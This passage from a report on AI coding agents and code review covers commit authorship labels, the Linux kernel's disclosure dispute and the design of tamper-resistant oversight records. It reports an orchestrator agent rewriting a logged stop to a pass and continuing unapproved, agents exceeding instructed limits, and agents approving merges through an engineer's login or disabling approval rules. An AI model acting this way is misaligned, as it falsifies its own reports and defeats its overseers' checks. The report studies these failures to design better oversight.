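A required reviewer can end up in the same position. Romanchuk and Bondar use "ritual review" to mean approval that no longer depends on understanding, and they attribute it to workload. They define a responsibility vacuum as a decision that nobody had both the authority to make and the capacity to understand in the time available. A reviewer can answer for each approval as long as the number of changes that need approval each day doesn't exceed the number the reviewer can understand. Once it exceeds some multiple of that number, they argue, understanding stops playing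 any part in the decision. They don't estimate the multiple, which they say varies with the reviewer, the tools and the difficulty of the changes.

When such a change fails, the reviewer points to the passing tests, but those tests may depend on the agent's own report that the work was complete. Everyone followed the procedure, but nobody who approved the change understood it. Romanchuk and Bondar stress that carelessness isn't the cause, so this can happen even to a conscientious reviewer.

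A colleague at the shop might have two hours a day for review and 40 agent changes waiting. If a careful review takes 20 minutes, she can understand six of them, so *G* is almost seven times *H*. If she divides her time equally, each change gets three minutes, which might be enough to notice a deleted security check but probably not to consider what happens when the payment provider responds late. If she approves all 40, including the retry fix, blaming her alone for the double charge would make her a moral crumple zone, because nobody could have checked all 40 properly in two hours.

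But the workload doesn't fully excuse her, because she could have read the six riskiest changes, including the one to payments, and left the other 34 waiting. Romanchuk and Bondar hold that even partial careful checking is impossible once the threshold is passed, which seems too strong, since she could keep it up for those six. They assume that every change needs its own approval and that the organisation values speed over careful checking. They also limit the argument to decisions that are hard or impossible to reverse. If 30 of the 40 changes were as easy to undo as a spelling correction, the argument would apply to only ten, and *G* would be less than twice *H*.

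The little evidence that exists doesn't show a sudden collapse. At the company where each reviewer's load roughly doubled, the revert rate held steady, though that company may not have reached the threshold, and many faults never lead to a revert. The number of changes is also a poor measure of load, since the handful of approvals a day in *Who Approved This?* could have covered thousands of changed lines.

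How much blame the colleague deserves depends on whether she had time to check the payment change and could have refused to approve it without being penalised. If she had the time and was free to refuse, but approved it unread, she is partly at fault and also misled anyone who relied on her approval. If her manager expected 40 approvals a day and marked her down for delays, most of the fault is the manager's. Many real cases will fall in between, because a reviewer can often hold back one worrying change but not 34.

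Romanchuk and Bondar describe three options. A company can limit its agents to the number of changes that people can understand. It can make someone responsible for a batch of changes or a whole system. Or it can let the automated system decide, and accept liability itself as an organisation, which they concede leaves no individual responsible for a particular decision. They compare the problem to high-frequency trading, where automated orders became too fast for people to oversee and regulators later added circuit breakers that halt the market.

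Making someone responsible for the system looks the most workable option for changes that merge without review. The shop could name its head of payments as owner of the rule for which payment changes agents may merge. She wouldn't have to read each change, but she would need the authority to tighten the rule, and time to examine a sample of the changes merged under it and every incident that follows. Without that authority and time, she could answer for the retry fix no better than the colleague with 40 changes waiting.

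## Labels written into commits, and what they leave out

The shop's head of payments can examine a sample of agents' changes only if she can find them. A simple way to mark them is with a commit trailer, a line at the end of the commit message made up of a name, a colon and a value. Both people and tools can read trailers, and a blank line separates them from the rest of the message.

The `git interpret-trailers` command adds and reads trailers. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance*, a guide for software teams, warns that trailers look like email headers but don't follow the same rules, so email software may misread them. Git doesn't check whether a trailer is true, so anyone who writes a commit message can put any name in one. Git also uses the message to calculate the commit's hash, so correcting a trailer later creates a new commit.

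### Four forms of label

OpenAI's Codex lists itself as a co-author of commits, according to *Codex CLI Commit Attribution*. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* defines a different trailer for the kernel. The Apache Software Foundation's unofficial draft, *Commit messages for AI-assisted code*, recommends another. In July 2026, software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis proposed a longer set of headers in *Documenting AI-generated code commits* on spinellis.gr.

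| Form | Example | Who writes it | What it records | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Codex** | `Co-authored-by: Codex <noreply@openai.com>` | The model | That Codex took part | Nothing |
| **Linux kernel** | `Assisted-by: LLM coccinelle sparse` | The contributor or their agent | That a large language model (LLM) helped, and any code-analysis tools used | Nothing |
| **Apache draft** | `Generated-by: Claude-3.5-Sonnet` | The committer | Which tool generated code | Nothing, though the rest of the message may describe it |
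| **Spinellis** | `AI-Model: gpt-5.5 medium`, among other lines | The developer, or a bot set up to do so | The tool, model, prompts, tokens and the AI's role | Nothing |

Codex's commits carried no such label until February 2026, which helps explain why so few of its commits in the mid-2025 data showed any sign of the agent. Codex now adds an instruction to the model's prompt, and the model writes the label itself. Models usually follow the instruction, but nothing enforces it.

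Under the Linux kernel's rules, AI assistants should add `Assisted-by` but must not add `Signed-off-by`, the line in which a person certifies that they have the right to contribute the code. The person who submits the patch is responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code in it. A sign-off therefore implies that someone accepted this duty, but doesn't show that they reviewed the code.

Apache's draft includes a sample message in which a developer says they "reviewed and edited" Copilot's code and describes the error cases they added by hand. This is more informative about human involvement than any of the labels. But the sample has no `Generated-by` line, so a search for that label would miss it.

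Spinellis's headers would help most after an incident, because they can preserve the prompts and the agent's replies. For the retry fix, a reply might show the agent's mistaken assumption about timeouts, and the commit would still contain that reply after the session's transcript was gone. Spinellis's list of AI roles includes code review, but this means review by the AI.

### Can a tool be a co-author?

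Attested Delivery objects to co-author lines for tools because the field is meant for people who share credit for the work. It cites the policy of the Linux distribution Fedora, under which the contributor is always the author and fully accountable. A second draft from the Apache Software Foundation, *"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags*, notes that under US law only a natural person can be an author, but it accepts a co-author line for a tool as a record of where code came from, without any legal claim. It also mentions a proposed alternative, `ai-assisted-by`, that avoids the ambiguity.

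Supporters of the co-author line point out that GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket already display co-authors, so reviewers can see that an agent took part without installing anything. A team could then, for example, require two human approvals for any pull request that Codex co-authored.

The wording of a label matters little for finding agents' code. Attested Delivery says readers can't cleanly distinguish a tool from a person with the same name, but Codex's default email address distinguishes them well enough.

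The choice of label matters more when readers use it to infer who did the work. If the retry fix lists a developer and an agent as co-authors, a reader may assume that the developer wrote part of it. `Assisted-by` can also mislead, because it treats the developer as the author even if the agent wrote everything. Attested Delivery acknowledges that its preferred trailer assumes a person is in the loop.

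### The kernel's dispute over naming the model

Until the summer of 2026, the kernel's rules asked contributors to name the tool and model, as in `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus`. On 1 July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* proposed writing only `LLM`, complaining that the kernel's history had become free advertising for AI companies and asking what use anyone would make of the details.

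Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for naming the model. If a court ruling on copyright went against a model, the project could find the affected commits. It could also find a model's commits if that model tended to introduce a certain kind of security flaw. Corbet would not guess whether the tag would ever be useful for either purpose. Only about 5% of the commits in the newest test version had the tag, so either search would probably have missed many commits.

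Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, valued the tag for a different reason. In an exchange quoted by Koolstra (2026), he said he wanted a "signal" that a patch involved an LLM so that he could review it accordingly. He didn't need the model's name for that, and he knew of companies that refuse to let it appear.

Corbet circulated the shorter version on 22 July in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* (2026), and it was in the kernel's documentation by September. In reply to the patch, Ryabitsev (2026) suggested that agents could also record how they had helped, as in `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`. This would give a reviewer more information than the model's name, though it relies on the agent's description of its own work.

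By October the maintainers wanted to drop the requirement. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), about 10% of the 18,533 commits in the latest development version had the tag, but kernel developers believed AI use was much more common. Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others deliberately ignored it. Kroah-Hartman now supported removing the rule.

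Contributors tag so few AI-assisted commits that a missing tag is almost no evidence that a commit was made without AI. Suppose AI helped with 40 of every 100 commits and contributors tagged 10 of those. A third of the 90 untagged commits would still involve AI.

Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, argued that the project should state its expectations even if some people evade them, according to OpenNET's *Линус Торвальдс раскритиковал предвзятое отношение к AI-инструментам* (2026). Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, replied that developers should understand their work and that he would not restrict which tools they use. That is a reasonable argument against banning AI, but requiring developers to disclose a tool doesn't stop them from using it.

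Posch's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) describes the maintainers' decision as already made, but Linuxiac cautioned on 16 October that the change to the documentation was not yet final. According to a news report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), the maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch, but suggested that contributors explain this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches.

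A cover letter gives the reviewer the same signal, but it isn't part of the commit, so an engineer tracing a fault years later would have to find it in the mailing list's archive. LPAR objects that nobody will readily be able to tell whether AI-written code introduced a defect, but engineers already couldn't tell this for untagged commits.

### Labels the developer didn't add

Automatic labels don't depend on contributors remembering a rule, but they can be wrong. Version 1.117 of Microsoft's VS Code editor changed a default so that the editor credited AI tools as co-authors more widely. A bug made it name Copilot as co-author of code that Copilot hadn't suggested, even for developers who had turned AI features off. Microsoft switched the default off in version 1.118 and released permanent fixes in 1.119, according to Attested Delivery.

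Attested Delivery objects to more than the bug. It says a label should be a deliberate statement, but the editor changed the message after the developer had last checked it. Defenders of automatic labels can point to the kernel, where labels depended on contributors' cooperation and most were probably missing. One faulty release doesn't show that automatic labels are less reliable overall.

Git can run a small script, called a hook, that adds a label to the drafted commit message before the editor opens, so the developer can check the label and correct it. Attested Delivery's script adds `Assisted-by` only when a setting identifies an agent. *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* has a script that credits Codex on every commit, including those a person wrote alone. When an agent makes the commit itself, it usually supplies the message directly, so no editor opens and nobody checks the label.

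When someone is searching for a fault, a false label wastes a few minutes, but a missing label can hide the change they need to find. A team that mainly wants to find agents' code should accept some false labels for this reason. False labels are a greater concern when a team uses labels to settle who owns the copyright.

### How labels disappear

Developers can switch off Codex's label by setting its text to blank. As of March 2026, administrators could not enforce the label through Codex's central policy file. *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* recommends putting the setting in the repository so everyone on the project shares it, but notes that a developer's own settings might override it.

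People also remove labels after an agent has added them. Corbet reported that at least one kernel maintainer stripped `Assisted-by` tags from patches before applying them.

A squash merge can accidentally remove labels. It combines all of a branch's commits into one new commit with a new message. If the person or agent doing the merge writes that message from scratch, the labels on the original commits don't reach the main branch. For example, the shop's retry fix could lose its label if whoever merges it tidies up the message.

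### Tying each line to a conversation

A trailer applies to a whole commit, even if an agent wrote three lines and a person wrote the other 200. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes an open format for recording which lines came from an agent. Cursor published version 0.1.0 in January as a request for comments. Each record lists the changed files, the conversations that contributed to each file and the lines each conversation produced. It can also identify the model, link to the conversation and include a fingerprint that lets tools recognise the lines if they move.

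To trace the shop's retry loop, an engineer would use Git's `blame` command to find the commit that last changed the line. They would then open the record for that commit, find the entry that covers the line and follow its link to the conversation.

The format is still rough. A valid record can omit the model, the link and even the commit. Cursor leaves each tool to decide where to store records and how to handle rebases, which move commits onto a newer version of the code. The sample records use the version number 0.1.0, which the format's own rule for version numbers doesn't allow.

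Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, handles some of these cases. When a supported agent edits a file, the extension records which lines the agent changed. After the commit, it stores this information in a Git note, which is attached to the commit but doesn't affect its hash. If a developer later squashes, rebases or amends the commit, the extension carries the information over to the new one.

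Git AI relies on agents to report which lines they wrote and rejects attempts to detect AI code from its appearance. One participant in the kernel discussion favoured detection because needless comments and rewrites usually make bad AI patches easy to spot. The kernel's AI reviewer could flag them. But detection would work best on careless patches and could miss an agent's well-written code that contains a subtle fault like the double charge.

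Self-reporting has gaps too. Git AI records nothing if the developer hasn't installed it or uses an agent it doesn't support. Its links to transcripts stop working once the transcripts are gone. A developer working alone keeps transcripts only on their own computer, while a team can set up a shared store.

Even a complete line-by-line record of who wrote the code doesn't show who read it. Agent Trace labels code as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and "mixed" covers AI code that a person edited. If the shop's colleague studies the retry fix for an hour and changes nothing, every line is still labelled AI. If she corrects one variable name without reading the rest, that line becomes mixed. Git AI's statistics also count "accepted" AI lines, which an auditor could mistake for lines that somebody reviewed.

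### Separate trailers for people, bots and models

In *Identity-Attributed Git Commits via Tier-Structured Trailers*, Morrison (2026) tries to stop people from putting any name they like in a commit trailer. The draft uses `Acted-By` for a person or organisation, `Executed-By` for a bot with delegated authority and `Drafted-With` for an AI model. Software that follows the draft must reject a commit that lists a model under `Acted-By`. The person or organisation can also sign the commit with a private key, and others can verify the signature with a public key published in the domain name system (DNS).

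The signature covers the tree hash, which Git calculates from all the project's files but not from the commit message or history. Morrison chose it so that the signature would stay valid after rebases and squash merges, but this works only if every file ends up identical. If another change has reached the shop's main branch in the meantime, rebasing the retry fix onto it produces a new tree hash, which the old signature doesn't match. Because the signature doesn't cover the commit message, anyone able to rewrite the commit could also delete the `Drafted-With` line without invalidating the signature.

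Unlike ordinary trailers, Morrison's distinguish the bot that executed a commit from the person it acted for. But an agent with access to a developer's key could sign as that developer, much as agents at Bashi AI approved changes through Manji's login. The draft is also a long way from becoming an internet standard. It is an individual's informational proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and the May 2026 version was due to expire on 19 November.

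### "Silent" agents that left labels

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) provides good evidence that commit labels help find agents' work. The study covers 349,156 pull requests from public GitHub repositories, dated from January 2025 to May 2026. All of them contained infrastructure code, the files that configure servers, networks and access rights.

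They counted an agent as disclosed if an AI account had opened the pull request or if the pull request's own details identified the agent. They then searched the commits in the remaining pull requests for silent agents, using 14 rules that matched co-author trailers, phrases such as "Generated with Claude Code", and agents' email addresses or accounts. One matching commit was enough to count a pull request as involving a silent agent.

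A search of pull request details alone would have missed the silent agents, which were identifiable only from their commits and accounted for 72% of all the agent pull requests found. The study counted agents that left no trace in their commits as people, so it can't show how much agent-written code remains hidden.

| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Merge rate compared with people's in the same repository |
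|---|---|---|---|
| People, with no trace of an agent | 199,343 | 78.9% | |
| Silent agents | 27,842 | 87.4% | 4.0 percentage points lower |
| Disclosed agents | 10,779 | 76.3% | 10.4 percentage points lower |

The last column also adjusts for the infrastructure tool and the size and date of the change. Silent agents have the highest overall merge rate because developers tend to use them in repositories that accept most changes. In those repositories, 86.2% of people's pull requests merged, compared with 75.6% elsewhere.

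In the table, disclosed agents' pull requests merged less often, and in a smaller sample they were still 8.4 percentage points less likely to merge after adjusting for the type of change. Disclosure may not be the cause, because the two groups also differed in how they worked. Many disclosed agents opened the pull request themselves, whereas a silent agent's work usually arrived through a developer, who may have checked it first. Copilot's changes merged 86.6% of the time when a developer pushed them and 70.3% when Copilot opened the pull request. Claude's changes merged at nearly the same rate whether or not the pull request disclosed Claude's involvement.

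Maintainers could also have seen the silent agents' labels in the commits, so the study can't isolate the effect of disclosure. An experiment could do so by showing maintainers the same changes, with the label visible to some and hidden from others. Barrak and colleagues also read 60 refused agent pull requests and found only four closures that explicitly concerned agent-generated work, all involving disclosed agents. But no reason was available for 27 of the 60, so maintainers may have objected to agents more often than they said.

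A contributor who sees these merge rates may still decide that leaving the label off is safer. On one narrow measure, maintainers would have little reason to penalise labelled changes. In 2,645 matched pairs, agents introduced settings that might waste computing resources at almost the same rate as people did (10.4% for agents and 10.3% for people).

### Why a label can't prove review

In another message in the kernel discussion, someone asked how much LLM help should require the tag. The examples included a patch that an LLM wrote from a single prompt and an LLM-written patch that a person carefully reviewed line by line. Both could have the same `Assisted-by: LLM` tag, although the first may have had no human review.

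The kernel has a separate trailer, `Reviewed-by`, for recording review. Corbet's July patch listed three people under it, and another developer offered his own in a public reply. Because reviewers usually give these lines by email, others can check that the named person sent one. But Git accepts the line without any such email, so the shop's agent could type `Reviewed-by` and the colleague's name into its own commit.

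Trailers also have a timing problem, because the agent writes them when it makes the commit, before anyone can review the finished version. If the colleague reads the retry fix and then adds `Reviewed-by` to its message, the commit gets a new hash, and her GitHub approval refers to a revision that is no longer the latest. A squash merge can add the line to the final commit, but the person or agent carrying out the merge writes it. Reliable evidence of her review has to come from her and refer to the exact revision she read, so the team needs to keep it outside that commit, for example in a platform log or a signed attestation.

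## How a pipeline can record the level of oversight reliably

A pipeline should work out the level of oversight only from evidence that the coding agent can't write. This rules out commit trailers whenever the agent writes the commit message, and any log that the agent keeps about its own work.

### An agent that kept its own log

*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) examined what happens when an agent keeps such a log. Abdo and Brom had used Claude Code for nine pieces of work in seven projects, including a Fortran solver, technical books and the paper itself. An orchestrator agent handed out tasks, each with a list of the files that the agent doing the task could change. After each block of tasks, the orchestrator compared the project's files with an inventory from the start of the round. If it found a change not declared in any task, it was instructed to log the change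 and stop.

The logs contain 247 of these checks. The orchestrator reported undeclared changes in 11 of them, and only four of those 11 checks stopped the work. Most of the 11 were harmless. A file-syncing program caused six, and three were changes that Abdo and Brom had requested or authorised partway through. But the orchestrator also recorded some undeclared changes as clean, and at least three times it took a new inventory that included changes made outside any task.

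In one project, the orchestrator logged a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to change the entry to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the original entry remained. Four minutes later the orchestrator checked the next block without having heard from either researcher.

The study is clearly limited, because Abdo and Brom designed the workflow, were its only users and had Claude Code analyse the logs. Nobody can recompute the 247 checks either, because the orchestrator saved inventories only for whole rounds. Even so, a single attempt to rewrite an entry shows that an auditor can't rely on a log the agent can edit. Abdo and Brom suggest that ordinary software should run the checks and enforce the stops, but they haven't tested this. They also cite a study of scientific software in which agents exceeded limits that existed only in their instructions, in one case reaching 67 iterations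 against a limit of 30.

### Accounts, approvals and settings

*Who Approved This?* ends with a checklist that covers most of a better design. In it, Manji proposes eight measures for teams whose agents work through a platform such as GitHub. Bashi AI had only one of them in place during the study, so the other seven are sensible but untested proposals.

The team first gives each agent role its own account. The online shop might have `shop-coder` for the agent that writes changes and `shop-reviewer` for the agent that reviews them. These accounts help only if the agents can't also use a person's login. An agent running on a developer's laptop may find the developer's access token in a settings file, so the shop should run its agents on a separate virtual machine that holds only their own credentials.

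Agents' approvals can count even when agents have separate accounts, because on GitHub the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews. Manji therefore proposes using the code owners file, which lists who is responsible for each part of the code. If the file names only people and the merge gate requires a code owner's approval, agents can still review changes, but their approvals don't satisfy the gate. The shop could leave its help pages without an owner so that an agent's approval is enough there. It should also make a person the owner of the file itself. Otherwise one agent could propose a new list of owners and another could approve it.

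Only people should be able to change the protection settings. At Bashi AI, an agent session had issued every settings change that Manji found in the transcripts. Removing agents' administrator rights may not be enough, because GitHub also lets a team list accounts that can bypass a rule. Farrag and Saber found vendors asking for this kind of exemption. If a rule about commit authors blocks Copilot's cloud agent, GitHub suggests adding the agent to the bypass list. Cursor's merge queue needs the right to bypass a repository's merge restrictions. A team that grants either request should check which other rules the exemption lets the agent skip.

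A separate account for the agent also lets developers approve pull requests that they asked the agent to write. GitHub prevents this for Copilot's cloud agent, but it treats `shop-coder` as a different author from the developer who started the session. To catch these approvals, the pipeline has to record who started each session and compare that person with the approver.

### Sessions, revisions and tests

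Manji suggests putting a session identifier in every review and merge message. If the agent is responsible for writing the identifier, though, it could omit it or copy another session's. The program that launches the session is a better source. It can issue a short-lived access token for each session and record which token belongs to which session in a place the agent can't edit. The shop can search GitHub's audit log by access token, so it should be able to trace an action to its session without relying on the agent's text.

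According to Farrag and Saber, Cursor's cloud agents can already obtain something similar, a token that identifies the run and expires after five minutes. However, any process on the agent's virtual machine that can reach the token service can request one. The token also accompanies network requests rather than commits, so it can't identify the session that produced a line of code.

Approvals and test results both have to refer to the head revision. GitHub can cancel stale approvals, and it can also require approval from someone other than the last person who pushed. Manji recommends the second setting but hasn't tested how it works when the last push came from a script that only brings a branch up to date with main.

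Bashi AI had adopted only one item on the checklist. Its merge script now reads the result of the required test on the head revision instead of a combined summary. The record should also list the jobs that ran, because the test's name doesn't identify them. On 7 October the company split its required test, called `test`, from a single job into several parallel jobs that report under the same name, so a pass in September and a pass in late October cover different checks.

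Reviewers should also request changes instead of attaching a condition to an approval, since the gate ignores the condition.

### Exceptions and a scheduled recheck

An exception is anything that lets a change skip the usual rules, such as an administrator's bypass or an emergency merge. GitHub's April 2026 list of audit-log events includes entries for changes to the required number of approvals, the code-owner requirement, the list of accounts that can bypass protection, and whether the rules apply to administrators. Another entry, `protected_branch.policy_override`, appears when an administrator overrides a requirement. It has a field called `reasons`, but it is unclear from the list whether this contains the administrator's own explanation, so the team should write down an explanation for each override.

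A search for overrides would miss some exceptions. The script at Bashi AI set the required number of approvals to zero for ten seconds and merged during that time, so there was no approval requirement to override. The pipeline therefore has to match the times of settings changes with the times of merges, and copy each entry to storage that agents can't edit.

The team then reruns Manji's gate check on past merges at regular intervals. Checking 786 pull requests takes about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so a team could run it every night. The script has to request every run of the required test, because GitHub returns only the latest by default, and that could hide an earlier failure.

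Results should be reported separately for each destination branch. Bashi AI's combined result from 3 October, 267 passes in 273 merges, looks close to perfect but doesn't show that merges to branches other than main had failures.

Manji also compared the commits on main with the list of merged pull requests. He found seven commits that had reached main directly, all while the company was setting up the repository. This comparison is worth repeating because that list can be incomplete. Farrag and Saber note that Cursor's merge queue can leave a merged pull request marked as closed on GitHub, so a recheck that starts from the list would miss it.

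| Manji's proposal | Status at Bashi AI |
|---|---|
| Separate agent accounts, approval from a code owner who is a person, and settings that only people can change | Untested |
| Approval of the latest push by someone other than the person who pushed it | Untested |
| A session identifier in every review and merge message | Untested |
| A decision about which branches the gate covers | Untested |
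| Merge tools that read the required test on the head revision | In use |
| A scheduled recheck, with results for each branch | Run once, for the study |
| A log of every settings change, and a history of what the required test contains | Untested |
| Regular questions to reviewers about what they read | Asked once, for the study |

### What GitHub records, and for how long

In its audit log, GitHub marks agents' actions with the field `actor_is_agent` and identifies the session with `agent_session_id`.

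GitHub lists fields that identify agents for some events but not others. In its April list, `actor_is_agent` appears for opening a pull request and submitting a review, but not for merging, where the only marker is `actor_is_bot`. In August, Farrag and Saber found `agent_session_id` listed only for opening a pull request. Actual entries may contain more than these lists show, since according to GitHub's page on agents, the session field appears whenever a session causes an event. A team can check by having its agent approve and merge a test change and then reading the entries.

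The entry for a submitted review does not include the verdict or what the reviewer assessed, but it has a review identifier that the pipeline can use to fetch the verdict and revision from the pull request's record.

In November 2026 GitHub added fields to its API that identify Copilot's reviews and comments. They also show a review's effort level when that information is available. The fields make it easy to tell Copilot's approvals from people's, but they don't do the same for other companies' agents.

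| Record | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Audit-log entries, including submitted reviews | 180 days |
| The same entries through GitHub's REST API | Up to seven months |
| Git events, such as pushes | Seven days |
| Claude Code transcripts on the developer's computer | 30 days by default |
| Anthropic's own copies of commercial customers' sessions | 30 days as standard |

GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization* confirms the 180-day and seven-day limits that Farrag and Saber reported. Only customers on GitHub's Enterprise Cloud plan can use the audit-log API. Exports of Git events also omit pushes made through the browser or the API, so an ordinary merge in the browser leaves no Git event to export, even on the same day. A team can avoid these limits with webhooks, which notify its own server as events happen. The server can store each review and merge for as long as the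 team needs.

Anthropic also confirms that Claude Code keeps transcripts for 30 days by default. A team can lengthen the period, and administrators can set it for everyone. Claude Code normally keeps transcripts of sessions from the Claude desktop app until someone sets a limit. Users can also stop Claude Code from writing transcripts, so a missing transcript isn't necessarily suspicious. A team can't count on getting a copy from Anthropic later, because Anthropic normally keeps commercial customers' data for only 30 days and lets some of them choose to have none kept.

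The transcripts are plain files protected only by the operating system's permissions, so an agent that can run commands as the developer could alter or delete its own transcript. This breaks the design rule, as the orchestrator's log did. The launching program should copy each transcript to protected storage while the session is running.

### One change, field by field

Suppose the shop has followed these steps. The colleague noticed that the retry fix didn't send a reference number, the agent added one, and she approved the new head revision. The pipeline would then assemble the following record, which is invented for illustration.

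| Field | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| **Change** | Pull request 812, into main | Pull request record |
| **Head revision** | `9f3c2a` | Pull request record |
| **Commit on main** | `b71e08`, made by a squash merge | Git |
| **Author** | `shop-coder`, an agent account | Pull request record and the shop's list of agent accounts |
| **Session** | `s-4471`, started by the developer who assigned the task | Launching program's log |
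| **Transcript** | Archived copy, with its hash | Transcript archive |
| **Required test** | Passed on `9f3c2a`, 10:03 to 10:11, eight jobs | Test records |
| **Approval** | Colleague's account, on `9f3c2a`, at 10:40 | Review record |
| **How she approved** | In a browser, on a computer where no agent runs | Audit log and the shop's list of computers |
| **Independent approver** | Yes, she didn't start the session or push any code | Comparison of accounts |
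| **Reviewer's note** | "Provider needs the same reference number on each attempt. Simulated a late response and saw one charge." | Review text |
| **Rules in force** | One approval from a code owner, no bypass | Copy of the settings at the time of the merge |
| **Merge** | GitHub's auto-merge, at 10:41 | Pull request record |
| **Exceptions** | None | Exception log |
| **Level of oversight** | A person decided | Calculated |

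The record needs both hashes because a squash merge creates a new commit. The colleague approved `9f3c2a`, but an engineer tracing a fault on the main branch will find `b71e08`.

`shop-coder` wrote the code and so determined the head revision. It also influenced the transcript, which contains its messages, but it couldn't write any of the fields that determine the level. The colleague's note doesn't affect the level either, because software can't judge whether a note is true. The note is kept so that a person can later repeat her simulation.

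### From the record to a level

The pipeline can turn such a record into a level with a short rule:

1. If the evidence needed for the other steps is missing, the level is unknown.
2. If no approval of the head revision stood at the time of the merge, there was no approval.
3. If a person's account gave the approval, and the shop can show that no agent could use that account, a person decided.
4. If a person's account gave the approval but the shop can't show this, the record says that a person's account approved and the decider is unknown.
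5. If only an agent's account approved and a written policy allowed it to, an agent approved under a policy. If no policy allowed it, the pipeline records no approval and adds an exception.

The rule gives these results for the shop.

| What happened | Recorded level |
|---|---|
| The colleague reads the retry fix and approves it in her own browser | A person decided |
| The colleague clicks "approve" in her own browser without reading | A person decided |
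| An agent approves through a login that it shares with the colleague | A person's account approved, decider unknown |
| Copilot approves a help-page correction in a directory where the shop allows this | An agent approved under a policy |
| An administrator switches off the approval rule and merges | No approval |
| An investigator asks about a merge two years later, and the shop kept no copies | Unknown |

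A colleague who approves a change without reading it gets the same level as one who reads it first. The rule can establish that she made the decision, but no field records how much she read. An auditor who needs to know that has to rely on her note or ask her.

A form without an "unknown" option would push people and software towards false answers. If Bashi AI had offered only "person" and "agent", a script reading GitHub's records would have labelled the 71 disputed approvals as a person's. Incident responders can check a change marked "unknown", but would probably skip one wrongly recorded as approved by a person. Managers can also track the share of unknowns, since a rise suggests that someone has started sharing a login or that a log has stopped working.

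### The same record with a shared login

If an agent session ran on the colleague's laptop and approved the retry fix through her login, the record would show the same account, revision, time and test result as if she had approved it herself. The session could also write a convincing note about a simulation it never ran. A rule based only on account type would classify the approval as a person's decision.

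For actions outside the browser, GitHub's audit log records how the user authenticated, and its fields for a submitted review include the access token. Manji's sessions submitted their approvals with commands, 57 times through a script and 31 times directly, so the log might have distinguished them from approvals clicked in a browser. It wouldn't have shown who decided, because people also use command-line tools and some agents can operate a browser. An approval through a token is therefore a reason to record the decider as unknown, but an approval without one doesn't prove that a person decided.

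At Bashi AI, the rule would record the decider as unknown for all 263 merges into main, not only for the 71 that Manji singled out, because the engineers' agents also used the engineers' accounts. The rule would probably disregard some real human decisions. The company can improve later records by separating the agents' accounts from the engineers', but it can't repair the old ones.

If the shared login also has administrator rights, the agent could change the code owners, the required approvals or the bypass list. The copy of the settings in the record would then show rules that the agent had chosen, so the team needs to separate the accounts before it builds anything else.

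### Signing the record

An administrator can edit a record in an ordinary database after an incident. An attestation makes later changes detectable. The pipeline writes a statement about a revision, identified by its hash, and signs the statement with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the statement and whether it has changed since.

in-toto, an open framework for securing the steps that produce software, provides a standard format for this. Its attestations have a subject, which for the shop would be the two hashes `9f3c2a` and `b71e08`, and a predicate, which holds the claims about that subject. The shop could put the fields of its record in the predicate. SLSA uses attestations in this format to describe how software was built and how a source revision came about. A deployment system could then refuse any payment change whose attestation lacks the level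 "a person decided".

The shop could use two signatures. The pipeline signs the facts it collected, and the colleague signs a statement that she accepts revision `9f3c2a`. Her key should be on a hardware device that signs only when someone touches it. An agent on her laptop could still request a signature when she expects to touch the device for something else, so the device makes misuse harder but doesn't rule it out.

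Farrag and Saber explain that in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore (a related signing project) establish that a step took place and that a named identity carried it out, but not that a person reviewed the change. If the colleague signs without reading, the signature is as valid as if she had studied the code. If the pipeline wrongly treats a shared account as hers, it will sign a false record, and the signature may make that record more convincing.

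The same limit applies to an agent's approval. An attestation could prove that version 7 of the shop's policy was in force and that the agent rated the change low risk under it, but not that it was wise to let agents approve that kind of change.

Signing is worth the effort mainly when the record's readers, such as an outside auditor or a customer after a breach, have reason to distrust the people who keep it. A small team that wants to find agents' changes quickly will gain more from separate accounts and a protected copy of its logs.

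### Secrets and personal data

The approval record contains little sensitive information, but the transcripts can contain almost anything. Anthropic warns that Claude Code saves file contents, command output and pasted text in unencrypted files, so if the agent opens a file of passwords, the passwords go into the transcript. Copying every transcript to one archive would help investigators, but it would also give an attacker a single place to look for the company's secrets.

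Anthropic suggests shortening the retention period to reduce this exposure, but that conflicts with keeping evidence for an audit. The shop can ease the conflict by keeping records for different periods, such as seven years for approval records, one year for transcripts of payment changes, and 90 days for other transcripts. Software can search for passwords and remove them before a transcript is archived, but it misses some. Blocking agents from reading credential files is safer.

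Storing the logs is cheap. In October 2025, Willison (2025) reported having 379 megabytes of Claude Code logs. If that was a month's worth, 50 developers like him would produce about 230 gigabytes a year, which would cost roughly $5 a month to keep at typical cloud prices. Agents now do far more work, but even a hundred times as much data would cost about $500 a month. Searching the logs is harder, because there are so many files. Manji's computer alone held about 2,170 session files that had been active within just over a month.

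### Watching the reviewers

A detailed record of agents' work also shows what the people directing them do. In a preview for some large customers, GitHub can stream Copilot usage records that contain the user's identifier and the text of each request and response, up to a size limit. These records would help an investigator reconstruct what a developer asked for. They would also let a manager read a developer's confused questions and count how many they asked at different times of day.

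Staff who expect this may move their work to tools that the company doesn't log, which would make the evidence worse. The company can reduce this risk by letting responders and auditors open a transcript only for a stated reason, logging each access, and banning the use of review records in performance assessments.

A team would learn more by asking its reviewers every few months what they read and what they leave to agents, as Manji proposes, than by timing how long each reviewer has the diff open. Ten seconds on a thousand lines would be good evidence of a careless approval, but a long time proves little, since a reviewer can leave the page open without reading it, and people who know about the timer will soon do so. A timer would also damage the trust that the reviewers' answers depend on.

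### Reviewers who tick boxes

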